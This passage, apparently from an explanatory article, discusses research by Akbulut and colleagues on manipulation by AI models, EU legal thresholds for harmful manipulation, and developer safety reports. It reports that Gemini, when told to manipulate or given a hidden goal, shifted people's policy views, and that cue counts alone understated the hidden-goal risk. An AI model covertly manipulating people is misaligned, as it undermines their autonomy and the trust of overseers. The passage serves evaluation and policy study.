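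The threshold is high for good reason. Advertisers, charities and political parties all try to change people's decisions, often by playing on their emotions. Without a requirement of significant harm, a ban backed by fines of this size could reach a great deal of ordinary persuasion. But the threshold also means that even a system that behaved exactly as Gemini did when told to manipulate would probably be legal if it only won signatures and small donations.

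Akbulut and colleagues measured effects below the legal threshold partly because small harms to individuals may add up to a large one for society. They point out that the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code for developers under the AI Act, also defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. They argue that pre-release tests should also cover the process of manipulation, because a developer can reliably observe at that stage how a model behaves but not how it will later affect people.

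Developers have begun to mention manipulation, or something close to it, in their own documents. Akbulut and colleagues cite model cards and similar documents from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI. Google had reported some of the Gemini results in the model card for Gemini 3 Pro and in a report under its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on severe risks from its models. The later paper added the cue counts and the detailed comparisons between subjects and countries. A developer that relied on cue counts alone would have judged Gemini much safer when given only a hidden goal than when instructed to manipulate, even though it changed almost as many people's minds about policy.
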